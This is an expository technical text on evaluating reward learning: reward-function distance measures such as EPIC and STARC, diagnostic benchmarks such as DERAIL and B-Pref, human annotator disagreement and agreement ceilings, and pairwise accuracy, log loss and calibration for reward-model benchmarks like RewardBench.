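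The added 5 is harmless here because each trip receives it once, but it can change the best plan when a program receives it at every step and can choose when to stop. If each step scores −1, the best plan is to stop immediately. Under 2R + 5, each step scores 3, so the best plan is to continue as long as possible. The theory behind Gleave's method avoids this problem by treating every run as endless and discounting later rewards, so a constant adds the same total to every plan.

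### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their measure EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It has three steps.

1. **Remove shaping.** EPIC first puts each function into a standard form that leaves out shaping, the harmless γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) terms:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the situation before a step, a is the action, and s′ is the situation after it. The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 3, their average also falls by 3. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The same happens at s′, and the last term removes any constant.

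2. **Correlate.** EPIC samples many steps and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised functions. Doubling one function or adding 5 to it doesn't change the correlation.

3. **Convert to a distance.** The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative one.

The three trips involve no shaping, so only the last two steps affect them. Those steps give 2R + 5 a distance of 0 from R, and 4 − R a distance of 1.

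Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret (lost reward) of the best policy for the learned reward is at most a constant times the EPIC distance, so regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments with different rules of movement. But the constant can be so large that a distance of 0.05 guarantees little by itself. One factor in the constant, K, reflects how far the sampled steps under-represent the steps that the trained policies take. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of situations squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for a toy world with 32 situations and 4 actions.

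EPIC is also useful when benchmark makers can query the true objective only a limited number of times. They can use the results to fit a stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true function, a learned function at distance 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true function.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC draws the situations before and after a step independently, so it includes impossible steps, such as a robot crossing a room in an instant. A learned reward function is not trained on anything like these steps, so the rewards it assigns them are inaccurate.

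### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures that follow a similar plan but take account of what can happen in a particular environment. (STARC is short for standardised reward comparison.)

1. **Remove shaping and differences that average out.** With one flight in ten late, Nadia's flight was worth the same whether her reward function counted delays or not. STARC gives both functions the same standard form, and EPIC doesn't. One formula that does this is:

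   c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

S′ is drawn from the environment's real transition probabilities, and V(s) is the future reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would collect from s. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then return to that policy than to follow the policy from the start.

2. **Divide by size.** STARC divides each standardised function by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared values. This removes differences of scale.

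3. **Measure the distance between the results.** *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance so that it lies between 0 and 1.

Two functions are at STARC distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For larger distances, suppose a developer replaces policy 1 with policy 2 because the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that:

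true return lost ≤ U × (best − worst true return) × distance

U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. If U were 2, the distance were 0.05 and the range from worst to best were 1,000 points, the change could lower the score by at most 100 points. The bound holds for any two policies, so it still applies when training stops halfway.

They also prove a lower bound. There is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least another constant times the same range times the distance. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC guarantees neither when regret is measured against the range of achievable returns. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

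A STARC distance applies to only one environment. Nadia's two reward functions are at distance 0 when one flight in ten is late, but a strike that delays half the flights makes the distance positive, so a tester worried about strikes has to recompute it with the strike's delays. Gleave and colleagues point out that in an environment where actions make no difference, every policy has zero regret whatever the reward function, so no single distance can give a lower bound on regret in all environments.

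Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the measures track regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for the measure from the 2022 paper and 0.856 for a STARC measure that used the same type of norm. In a more realistic test with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distances by sampling. The estimates put four reward functions in the expected order of closeness to the true one, but gave a distance of about 0.9 for a function whose real distance was 0. This error probably arose because the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it. In large environments, the order of several learned reward functions is therefore more trustworthy than any one distance.

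### DERAIL's diagnostic tasks

Some programs copy behaviour without learning a reward function, so there is nothing for EPIC or STARC to compare. Test suites that include these programs have to score the reward the policy receives. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses a set of very simple tasks, each meant to test one thing. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for an expert, and each program gets 15 runs per task. The table shows four of the tasks.

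| Task | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A safe route leads to a reward of 1; a shortcut risks a penalty of 100 half the time | A method that assumes demonstrators control chance events does poorly; a corrected version does well |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Each step earns 1 point in one version and costs 1 in the other, and the agent can end the run early | Some programs match the expert on one version and do worse than random on the other |
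| Branching | Only ten correct two-way choices in a row lead to a reward | A program that learns from comparisons does worse than programs that learn from demonstrations |
| InitShift | The learner starts somewhere the expert never went | Programs that learn from demonstrations fail; the one that learns from comparisons finds it easy |

The last two rows show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of task. In Branching, random choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts. A demonstration shows the right path, but a program that learns by comparing its own attempts must first find it by chance. In InitShift, the demonstrations miss the relevant part of the environment, which comparisons of the learner's own attempts do cover. Anyone who tested on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method is better in general.

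Freire and colleagues used EarlyTerm to test three implementations of one imitation method that were supposed to be the same. Whatever the demonstrations showed, two tended to prolong every run and the third tended to end every run early.

The comparison learner performed at expert level in some EarlyTerm runs and at random level in others. It compared clips of equal length, which all earned the same reward, so it learned nothing from the comparisons. Its reward function kept its random starting values, which were sometimes good enough by luck, so a single run could have looked like successful learning.

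The tasks also helped Freire and colleagues improve the comparison learner. They suspected that it settled too early on familiar behaviour, so they made it act at random one time in ten when it produced clips for comparison. Its results became more stable, and it did better on Branching. Simple tasks like these reveal faults quickly, but passing them all is weak evidence that a method will work on a complicated one.

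### B-Pref's simulated teachers

B-Pref uses harder tasks. Two involve teaching simulated robots to walk, and two involve teaching a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues thought real human feedback would be too slow for testing many methods, so a program compares the clips using the task's true reward. Earlier studies had used a perfect teacher, and B-Pref adds five imperfect ones:

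- The oracle always chooses the clip with more true reward.
- The noisy teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it is least reliable when the clips are close.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The undecided teacher calls close pairs equal.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a moment 20 steps before the end of a clip has about an eighth of the weight of the last one.

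Lee and colleagues tested two existing methods, with ten runs for each result. Both did fairly well with the oracle, the skipping teacher and the undecided teacher, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones, so wrong answers hurt performance more than missing ones. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers gave better results than the oracle, so a method's score with a perfect teacher isn't always its upper limit.

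The failures with the noisy teacher are surprising, because both methods assume that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and this teacher does. A method can assume the right model of human error and still fail to learn from a limited number of noisy answers. B-Pref's teachers remain in use, and *RIME* (2024), which aims to make learning more robust to wrong answers, defines its teachers the same way.

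### Learning what an agent values

A more recent test hides several values from the learner, along with the weight an agent gives to each. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated firefighters who balance professionalism against saving as many people as possible, and drivers in a Shanghai road network who balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner first works out from comparisons how well each action serves each value, then uses an agent's behaviour to estimate the agent's weights.

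For a firefighter agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the learner estimated 0.201 and 0.800. It also predicted the firefighters' preferences between pairs of action sequences with more than 99% accuracy.

The learner reproduced the drivers' routes exactly but sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The learner estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

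The driver's regret is zero on this map. But on a map where saving fuel takes longer, the learned weights imply that the driver would accept about a third of a unit of extra travel time to save one unit of fuel (0.148/0.447), when the real driver would accept none. Only comparing the learned weights with the hidden ones reveals the mistake.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also gave the learner better information than people could. Each comparison included exactly how much better one option was, and the learner had access to the agents' complete policies instead of a few recorded trips. The result shows that correlated values are hard to separate even with nearly ideal data.

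### When the environment gives the answer away

A learner can score well on a hidden objective without learning anything about it. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens in common test environments. In many Atari games, a player who makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies. Programs driven only by curiosity have to avoid this to see anything new, so they tend to score well even though they never receive the game's reward.

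Another experiment used Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. A program that received the same reward at every time step reached 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score. The constant reward contained no information about hopping, but a run ends when the robot falls, so the program could collect more reward by keeping the robot upright.

In an Atari game, a program might do well without using the recordings at all, which is a problem for P.'s proposal. A tester can check for this by training a policy on a constant reward and using its score as the baseline. Suppose the Hopper expert earns 3,000 points, a learner 2,000, a policy trained on a constant reward 1,000, and random behaviour almost nothing. The learner's regret is about 0.33 against random behaviour but 0.5 against the constant-reward policy, because the second baseline excludes the 1,000 points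 that came from the environment.

In DERAIL's two EarlyTerm tasks, each step earns points in one version and loses points in the other, so a program with a built-in tendency to survive passes the first and fails the second. More generally, a tester can hide two opposed objectives in the same environment, and only a learner that uses the data can do well on both. Shah, Wild and their co-organisers chose Minecraft for their competition because people pursue so many different goals there that the environment doesn't suggest a particular one.

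### When the teacher makes the wrong mistakes

Simulated teachers may also make learning look easier than it is. B-Pref's mistaken teacher makes errors at the same rate whether it is comparing a fallen robot with a walking one or comparing two good walks. Its errors are also independent, so taking the majority judgment of three such teachers on the same pair reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

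Different people often make the same mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that methods for inferring rewards usually treat a person's errors as noise around the best choice, while people have systematic biases such as short-sightedness and risk aversion. If every traveller overlooks the same baggage fee, asking more of them will not correct the error.

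B-Pref's short-sighted teacher has only one systematic bias. Lee and colleagues made each imperfect teacher differ from the oracle in one way, to isolate the effect of that difference, and acknowledge that none may exactly match real behaviour. A tester can combine several faults in one teacher, but the combination is still the tester's guess about how people go wrong. P. suggested using recordings of people playing for a known score, which contain real human errors and still have a correct answer.

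### What a pass and a fail show

Before attributing a failure to the learner, the tester should train a policy on the true reward. If that policy also does badly, the training method may be at fault. In DERAIL's number-sorting task, for example, training on the true reward didn't reach expert level in every run. If the policy succeeds but the learner still fails across repeated runs, that is strong evidence against the learner's implementation. The learner had a fixed goal to find and a teacher more consistent than most people, and it is unlikely to do better without them. Another implementation of the same method may still pass, as the EarlyTerm results showed.

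Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the learner beats the constant-reward baseline, it has used the data to score higher on the hidden objective in that environment. If its reward function is also close to the true one, as measured by STARC, it has learned an objective that ranks policies in that environment nearly as the true one does. Neither result shows that the learner would cope with a new environment, or with teachers whose mistakes nobody has modelled.

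The experimenter must also be able to write down or compute the true objective. Researchers who study overoptimisation in language models avoid this requirement by substituting a large reward model for the true objective, but that model was trained on human judgments. For a request such as advice on a difficult letter, the correct answer has to come from people, so the tester needs to know how reliable their judgments are.

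## Collecting human judgments and finding the ceiling they set

Someone asks an AI assistant whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words. Another says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The pair comes from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four human annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives it as an example of annotators disagreeing over length. Neither side made a mistake, but most datasets would record one answer as better. The value of that record depends on how the dataset's makers collected the judgments and on how much careful people disagree.

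### Choosing the judges and the question

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of MultiPref's four judges for each pair were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where both members of each group agreed. These were the easier pairs, and across the whole dataset the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

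Six language models ranked in the same order whichever group judged them, because many of the differences between groups cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten models the order would change 86% of the time. A developer who reports "agreement with humans" should therefore say which humans, regardless of whose preferences ought to count.

The firm that supplies the annotators may matter too. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons through two vendors. One vendor's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while the other's, who judged the multilingual requests, mostly gave ratings near "about equal". The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual requests may have been easier, so that the responses being compared differed less.

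Instructions also change the result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the guidelines told annotators to judge the substance of an answer, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style. That suggests the guidance worked, although people don't always know or admit what swayed them. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a video dataset whose annotators rated trial batches of 200 pairs and discussed their conflicts until agreement stabilised. This makes the labels more consistent, but the annotators then share a standard that ordinary users never learned.

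### Pairs, ratings and ties

Annotators can compare two answers or rate each one separately. Ratings give more information, since they can show that both answers are bad, but they require people to use the scale the same way. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people rated how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.089 to 0.237. When two of them rated the same texts again, their new ratings had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than either person's correlation with their own first ratings. They had apparently come to use the scale more similarly.

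A comparison avoids this problem because each annotator applies the same personal scale to both answers. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had each annotator rate two answers to the same request in succession, to try to get some of the benefits of both ratings and comparisons.

When annotators can call a tie, the agreement figure can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement is therefore 44% if those cases count as disagreement and 90% if they count as agreement.

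Ties also arise when a tester combines votes. If MultiPref's two experts split, the tester may record a tie or use a fixed rule to pick the winner. Jha tried several conventions on the full dataset and found that experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs when every split counted as a tie, and on 29.8% when a rule favoured the first answer. HelpSteer3-Preference has no tie option, so annotators with no preference had to state a slight one, and some pairs tied only after averaging.

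### Order and the number of judges

People may favour an answer because they see it first or second, so testers should randomise the order. In MultiPref, the second answer won 1.78 times as often as the first. Annotators may have favoured the second position, or the better answers may have come second more often. Randomising the order rules out the latter. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average verdict was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), so there was almost no overall lean, although individual biases in opposite directions could still cancel out. Checking for order bias is even more important when language models are the judges. When Jha swapped the order, three models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

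Many datasets have only one judge per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mentions one in which only a small subset of comparisons had several. Adding judges helps more when most people already agree. If 90% of people prefer an answer, as with B-Pref's mistaken teacher, a majority of three judges picks it 97.2% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. A sensible compromise is to have one judge for most pairs and several for a random subset, and to publish each person's answers separately so that others can work out how much people disagreed.

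Dataset makers often use extra judges to remove disagreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added two judges when the first three differed widely, then kept the three ratings that agreed most. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping three that match would give perfect agreement on every pair.

The published figures reflect this filtering. HelpSteer2 reports a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings, and to 0.791 after they dropped the pairs with the widest remaining disagreement. By then they and their vendor had excluded about half of all annotations. HelpSteer3-Preference, which used similar filters, reports 0.890. When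 Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded HelpSteer2 judgments and inferred each annotator's preference from the two ratings, they got 0.389. For MultiPref they got 0.268. The unfiltered figures are the better guide for a developer whose users send every kind of request.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. Two people checking 200 pairs for *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 99.5% of them, yet kappa was 0.000. One person must have given the same answer 200 times and the other 199 times. Two people answering at random at those rates would also agree 99.5% of the time, so the high agreement isn't evidence that they would spot an exception.

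### The agreement ceiling

If careful people disagree, no model can predict all their choices. Suppose a share p of people prefers A to B, and a tester scores a model against the choice of one person drawn at random. A model that picks A is right with probability p, and a model that picks B is right with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is to pick the more popular answer:

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

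Two people drawn at random agree if both prefer A, which has probability p², or if both prefer B, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

Now suppose that p is 0.9 for half the items in a dataset and 0.6 for the other half.

| Items | Ceiling | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% |
| p = 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% |
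| Both halves together | 75% | 67% |

A model that always picks the more popular answer matches people's choices 75% of the time, while people match each other only 67% of the time. This doesn't make the model a better judge, because people were asked which answer they prefer, and those who honestly pick the less popular one agree with fewer people. A fairer comparison would ask people to guess what most others chose, which is the model's task.

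The same gap appears in real data. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models matched individual people's answers 64% and 65% of the time, while people matched each other 44% of the time. A program could show a similar gap without reading the pairs it judges. Suppose that for every pair, 60% of people answer "tie" and 20% choose each side. Two people then agree 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of the time and choose opposite sides 8% of the time, which is close to what the study found. A program that always answered "tie" would match 60% of people's answers. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of almost 80% between people and up to 90% between people and language models, and concludes that the models reliably reflect human preferences. That may be true, but exceeding human agreement doesn't establish it.

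### Estimating the ceiling from real judgments

A published agreement figure gives only a range for the ceiling. If two people agree at rate a, the ceiling is at least a, which it equals when people are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest. It is at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which it reaches when every item is equally contested. The ceiling is therefore between 67% and 79% for agreement of 67%, and between 80% and 89% for agreement of 80%. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 comparisons of legal answers, reports agreement of around 80%. That figure comes from a check on 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so its standard error is about five points.

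Averaging the size of the majorities among several judges tends to overestimate the ceiling. If opinion is evenly split on every item, the true ceiling is 50%. But three judges will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 67%, or 75%. The tester can avoid this error by using some judges to find the popular answer and a different judge to test it. This estimate tends to be too low, because the majority in a small group sometimes picks the less popular answer. Together, the two estimates give a range for the ceiling that narrows as the number of judges grows.

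The ceiling also depends on what counts as the correct label. Many test sets use a majority vote, which is easier to predict than one person's choice. With three votes per item, the ceiling in the example above rises from 75% to 81% (the average of 97.2% and 64.8%), even though people's preferences are the same.

These ceilings apply to a model that has no information about who is choosing. A model with that information could also predict the person's unusual tastes, and its ceiling depends on how consistently that person answers.

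### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. The answers responded to requests from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. Across 75 comparisons, people preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. They were consistent in 73.9% of cases when they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the overall figure has a standard error of about five points, but it suggests that people often change their verdict within days, even when judging answers to their own questions.

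Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They showed people two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

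Of 82 recruits, 52 answered enough questions to be included. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, they made it 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs. These percentages are much higher than 68%, partly because they measure how often people make their usual choice rather than how often two of their answers match. A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%.

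Boerstler and colleagues then looked for the cause of the inconsistency. Leaving out quick answers didn't make the remaining ones more consistent, and on the contested pairs people took longer when they went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain it either. The best explanation was that some decisions were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and people were less consistent when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. But the study had already excluded people who dropped out early and sessions in which someone failed an attention check, so haste may matter more in a group that hasn't been screened this way.

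### Separating the causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues went through disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to see why people had disagreed. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose different winners and at least one had a strong preference. By this standard, people disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The most common causes were these:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
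|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes. For example, the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" was unclear, and one answer described such a server while the other imitated its command prompt. Most of the disagreement came from differences in what people wanted rather than from careless work, which challenges the usual practice of treating a minority vote as noise. However, the researchers inferred the causes by examining the pairs, and the annotators might have given different reasons. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa was just under 0.6).

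*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the neutral term "human label variation" for all such differences. To separate the causes, a tester can plan for them in advance:

| Cause | The same person, asked again | Several people on one item | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Changes answers even on easy items | Stands alone where others agree | Include pairs with an obvious answer |
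| Unclear request | Mostly gives the same answer | Split by how they read it | State what the user meant and see whether the split shrinks |
| Differing taste | Gives the same answer | Split, often with the same people on the same side | Clarify the request and see whether the split remains |
| A close call or a change of mind | Changes answers, mostly on contested items | May split or agree | Ask on several dates: a close call goes back and forth, while a change of mind lasts |

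A pair with an obvious answer can be as simple as the same text shown twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were, and they gave pairs of identical texts the top rating in 46 of 48 cases, so they were paying attention. When they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating for overall similarity only 16 times out of 24. Inattention is unlikely to explain most of those changes. Annotation speed is a poor substitute for such checks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about.

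Comparing how often people agree with themselves and with others shows how much of their disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. If they agree with themselves no more often than with others, there is no sign of such differences. If they almost always repeat their own judgments but disagree with others, nearly all the disagreement is lasting. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a case in between. People who labelled social influence techniques in texts had an average agreement of 0.442 with their own earlier labels and about 0.32 with other people's, on a scale like kappa's. They differed from one another, but much of the disagreement came from their own inconsistency.

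Consistent answers aren't necessarily right. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time also passes a repeat test. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model repeated its own judgments of research papers more reliably than people repeated theirs, and warns against taking this as evidence of accuracy.

### Scoring against stable opinions

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeat questions to separate lasting disagreement between annotators from inconsistency, then scores classifiers with the inconsistency removed. It compares a classifier's decision with each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they could judge the item many times without remembering it. For a yes-or-no question, the method has four steps.

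1. **Estimate how often people depart from their primary label.** If each answer departs from it with probability f, independently of the others, two answers from the same person differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. Few annotators repeat enough questions for individual estimates, so the method pools items that are about equally contested.
2. **Correct the shares.** If a share p of the answers is "yes", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "yes" is (p − f)/(1 − 2f), with negative values set to zero.
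3. **Build a new test set** by drawing, for example, ten labels per item from the corrected shares.
4. **Score the classifier** against those labels with any ordinary metric.

The paper's main example is a dataset of online comments that annotators labelled as toxic or not. Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments about as contested as this one, so f is 0.176. The corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or 65%. The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, which doesn't follow from its formula. The correction makes the majority larger, but a sizeable minority still disagrees.

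The formula also gives a rough upper limit on the accuracy of a model that knows each person's tastes. In the study of ChatGPT users, people failed to repeat their preference 32% of the time, which makes f 0.20, so even a model that knew everyone's usual preference would match a given answer only about 80% of the time. The estimate is rough because some of those people may have called the comparison a tie the second time, and the formula allows only two answers.

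Gordon and colleagues first scored an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer and so gets a perfect score on an ordinary test set with majority labels. Its accuracy against primary labels was 99.7% for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence used, 79.5% for rating adult content and 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles. The evidence for the last figure is weaker because that dataset had no repeat questions, so the researchers had to estimate f from patterns across annotators. When the task was detecting toxic comments, 77% of the labels on comments the oracle flagged were "toxic", but these made up only 49% of all "toxic" labels. The rest were on comments that most people found acceptable.

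They also tested a real toxicity classifier. On the ordinary test set its ROC AUC was 0.973, meaning that it gave a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one about 97% of the time. Against primary labels this fell to 0.726, barely below the oracle's 0.734. The classifier may have a little more room to improve than this gap suggests, because the oracle gives only yes-or-no labels. A classifier that ranks comments by how many people find them toxic could beat the oracle on ROC AUC, though not on accuracy.

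To check the method, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, and took each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to its value under those labels and ROC AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained. The method also gives a classifier no credit for an answer that an undecided person would have accepted. It can recover only the annotators' opinions, so the ceiling will be wrong for eventual users who want something else.

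## Scoring predictions of people's choices on a fixed test set

The most common way to evaluate a reward model is to keep some human comparisons out of its training data and measure its pairwise accuracy on them. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the option people chose. The test needs no new human judgments or policy training, so a developer can run it in minutes.

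*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with scores from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The request concerns Schrödinger's cat, and the correct answer, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. A wrong answer that differs only in having "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scores 4.47, so the model narrowly passes that comparison. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scores 4.66, so the model fails by rating it above the correct answer.

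Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a probability of just over 50% against the short wrong answer and 45.5% against the long one. Both probabilities are close to 50%, but accuracy counts the first comparison as a full success and the second as a full failure.

### Log loss and calibration

Suppose again that a population splits 90/10 on half the items and 60/40 on the other half. One predictor gives the true share for every item, and another always gives the popular answer a probability of 99%. Both favour the popular answer on every item, so both reach the agreement ceiling of 75%.

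Log loss distinguishes them. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, averaged over the test set, and it is the penalty that reward models are trained to reduce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. On a 60/40 item, the 99% predictor has a loss of 0.01 when the person makes the popular choice and 4.61 when they don't, for an average of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61, or 1.85. The predictor that gives the true share averages 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or 0.67.

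| Probability given to the popular answer | Accuracy | Log loss, 90/10 items | Log loss, 60/40 items | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true share | 75% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Always 75% | 75% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Always 50% | 50% (tossing a coin) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always 99% | 75% | 0.47 | 1.85 | 1.16 |

The overconfident predictor is right three times out of four, but its log loss is still worse than if it had predicted a 50% chance every time, mostly because of the contested items. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a choice equals the share of people who make that choice, so 0.50 is the lowest average log loss a predictor could reach without knowing who is choosing.

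Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, a tester groups predictions by their stated probability and counts how often the predictions in each group are right. The 99% predictor is right 75% of the time, a gap of 24 percentage points. Calibration is not enough on its own, however. The predictor that always gives 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher than the minimum because it gives easy and contested items the same probability.

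Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten leaves its accuracy unchanged and makes its probabilities far more extreme. A tester can correct this kind of overconfidence by rescaling. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, took the gap between the two scores in each comparison and used half of a test set to fit a and b in:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × gap + b)))

On the other half, larger gaps went with higher accuracy. In the example above, rescaling would lower the predictor's confidence from 99% to 75% and its log loss from 1.16 to 0.56. It couldn't lower the loss to 0.50, because a predictor that is equally sure of every item doesn't distinguish the contested items from the rest.

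To measure how well a model predicts people, the tester also has to compute log loss on individual choices. If the test set records only the popular answer to each item, it rewards overconfidence, because the 99% predictor's loss falls to 0.01 while the truthful predictor's is 0.31.

### From RewardBench to RewardEval

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. It had 2,985 requests, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in the categories Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the pairs came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two existing tests of chatbots, and the RewardBench team checked the labels by hand. Other pairs compared correct code with buggy code. Many of the first 30 or so models tested struggled with rejected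 answers that looked good but addressed a different question.

RewardBench now leaves little room to tell good models from better ones, because one model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, already scores 95.1% on it, according to a comparison table in Peng and colleagues.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 items. Most items consist of a request, one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right answer highest. *RewardEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the same abstract as *RewardBench 2* apart from the benchmark's name, so it is evidently the published version of the same work.

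| Domain | Items | Example | How the team decided what was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The differences between Test and one-day cricket | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The root meaning of "politics", with an emoji after every sentence | A program checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | The type of a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° | Majority answer of several models, then a manual check |
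| Safety | 450 | A guide to building a tattoo gun at home | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 | The wrong answers responded to an altered request |
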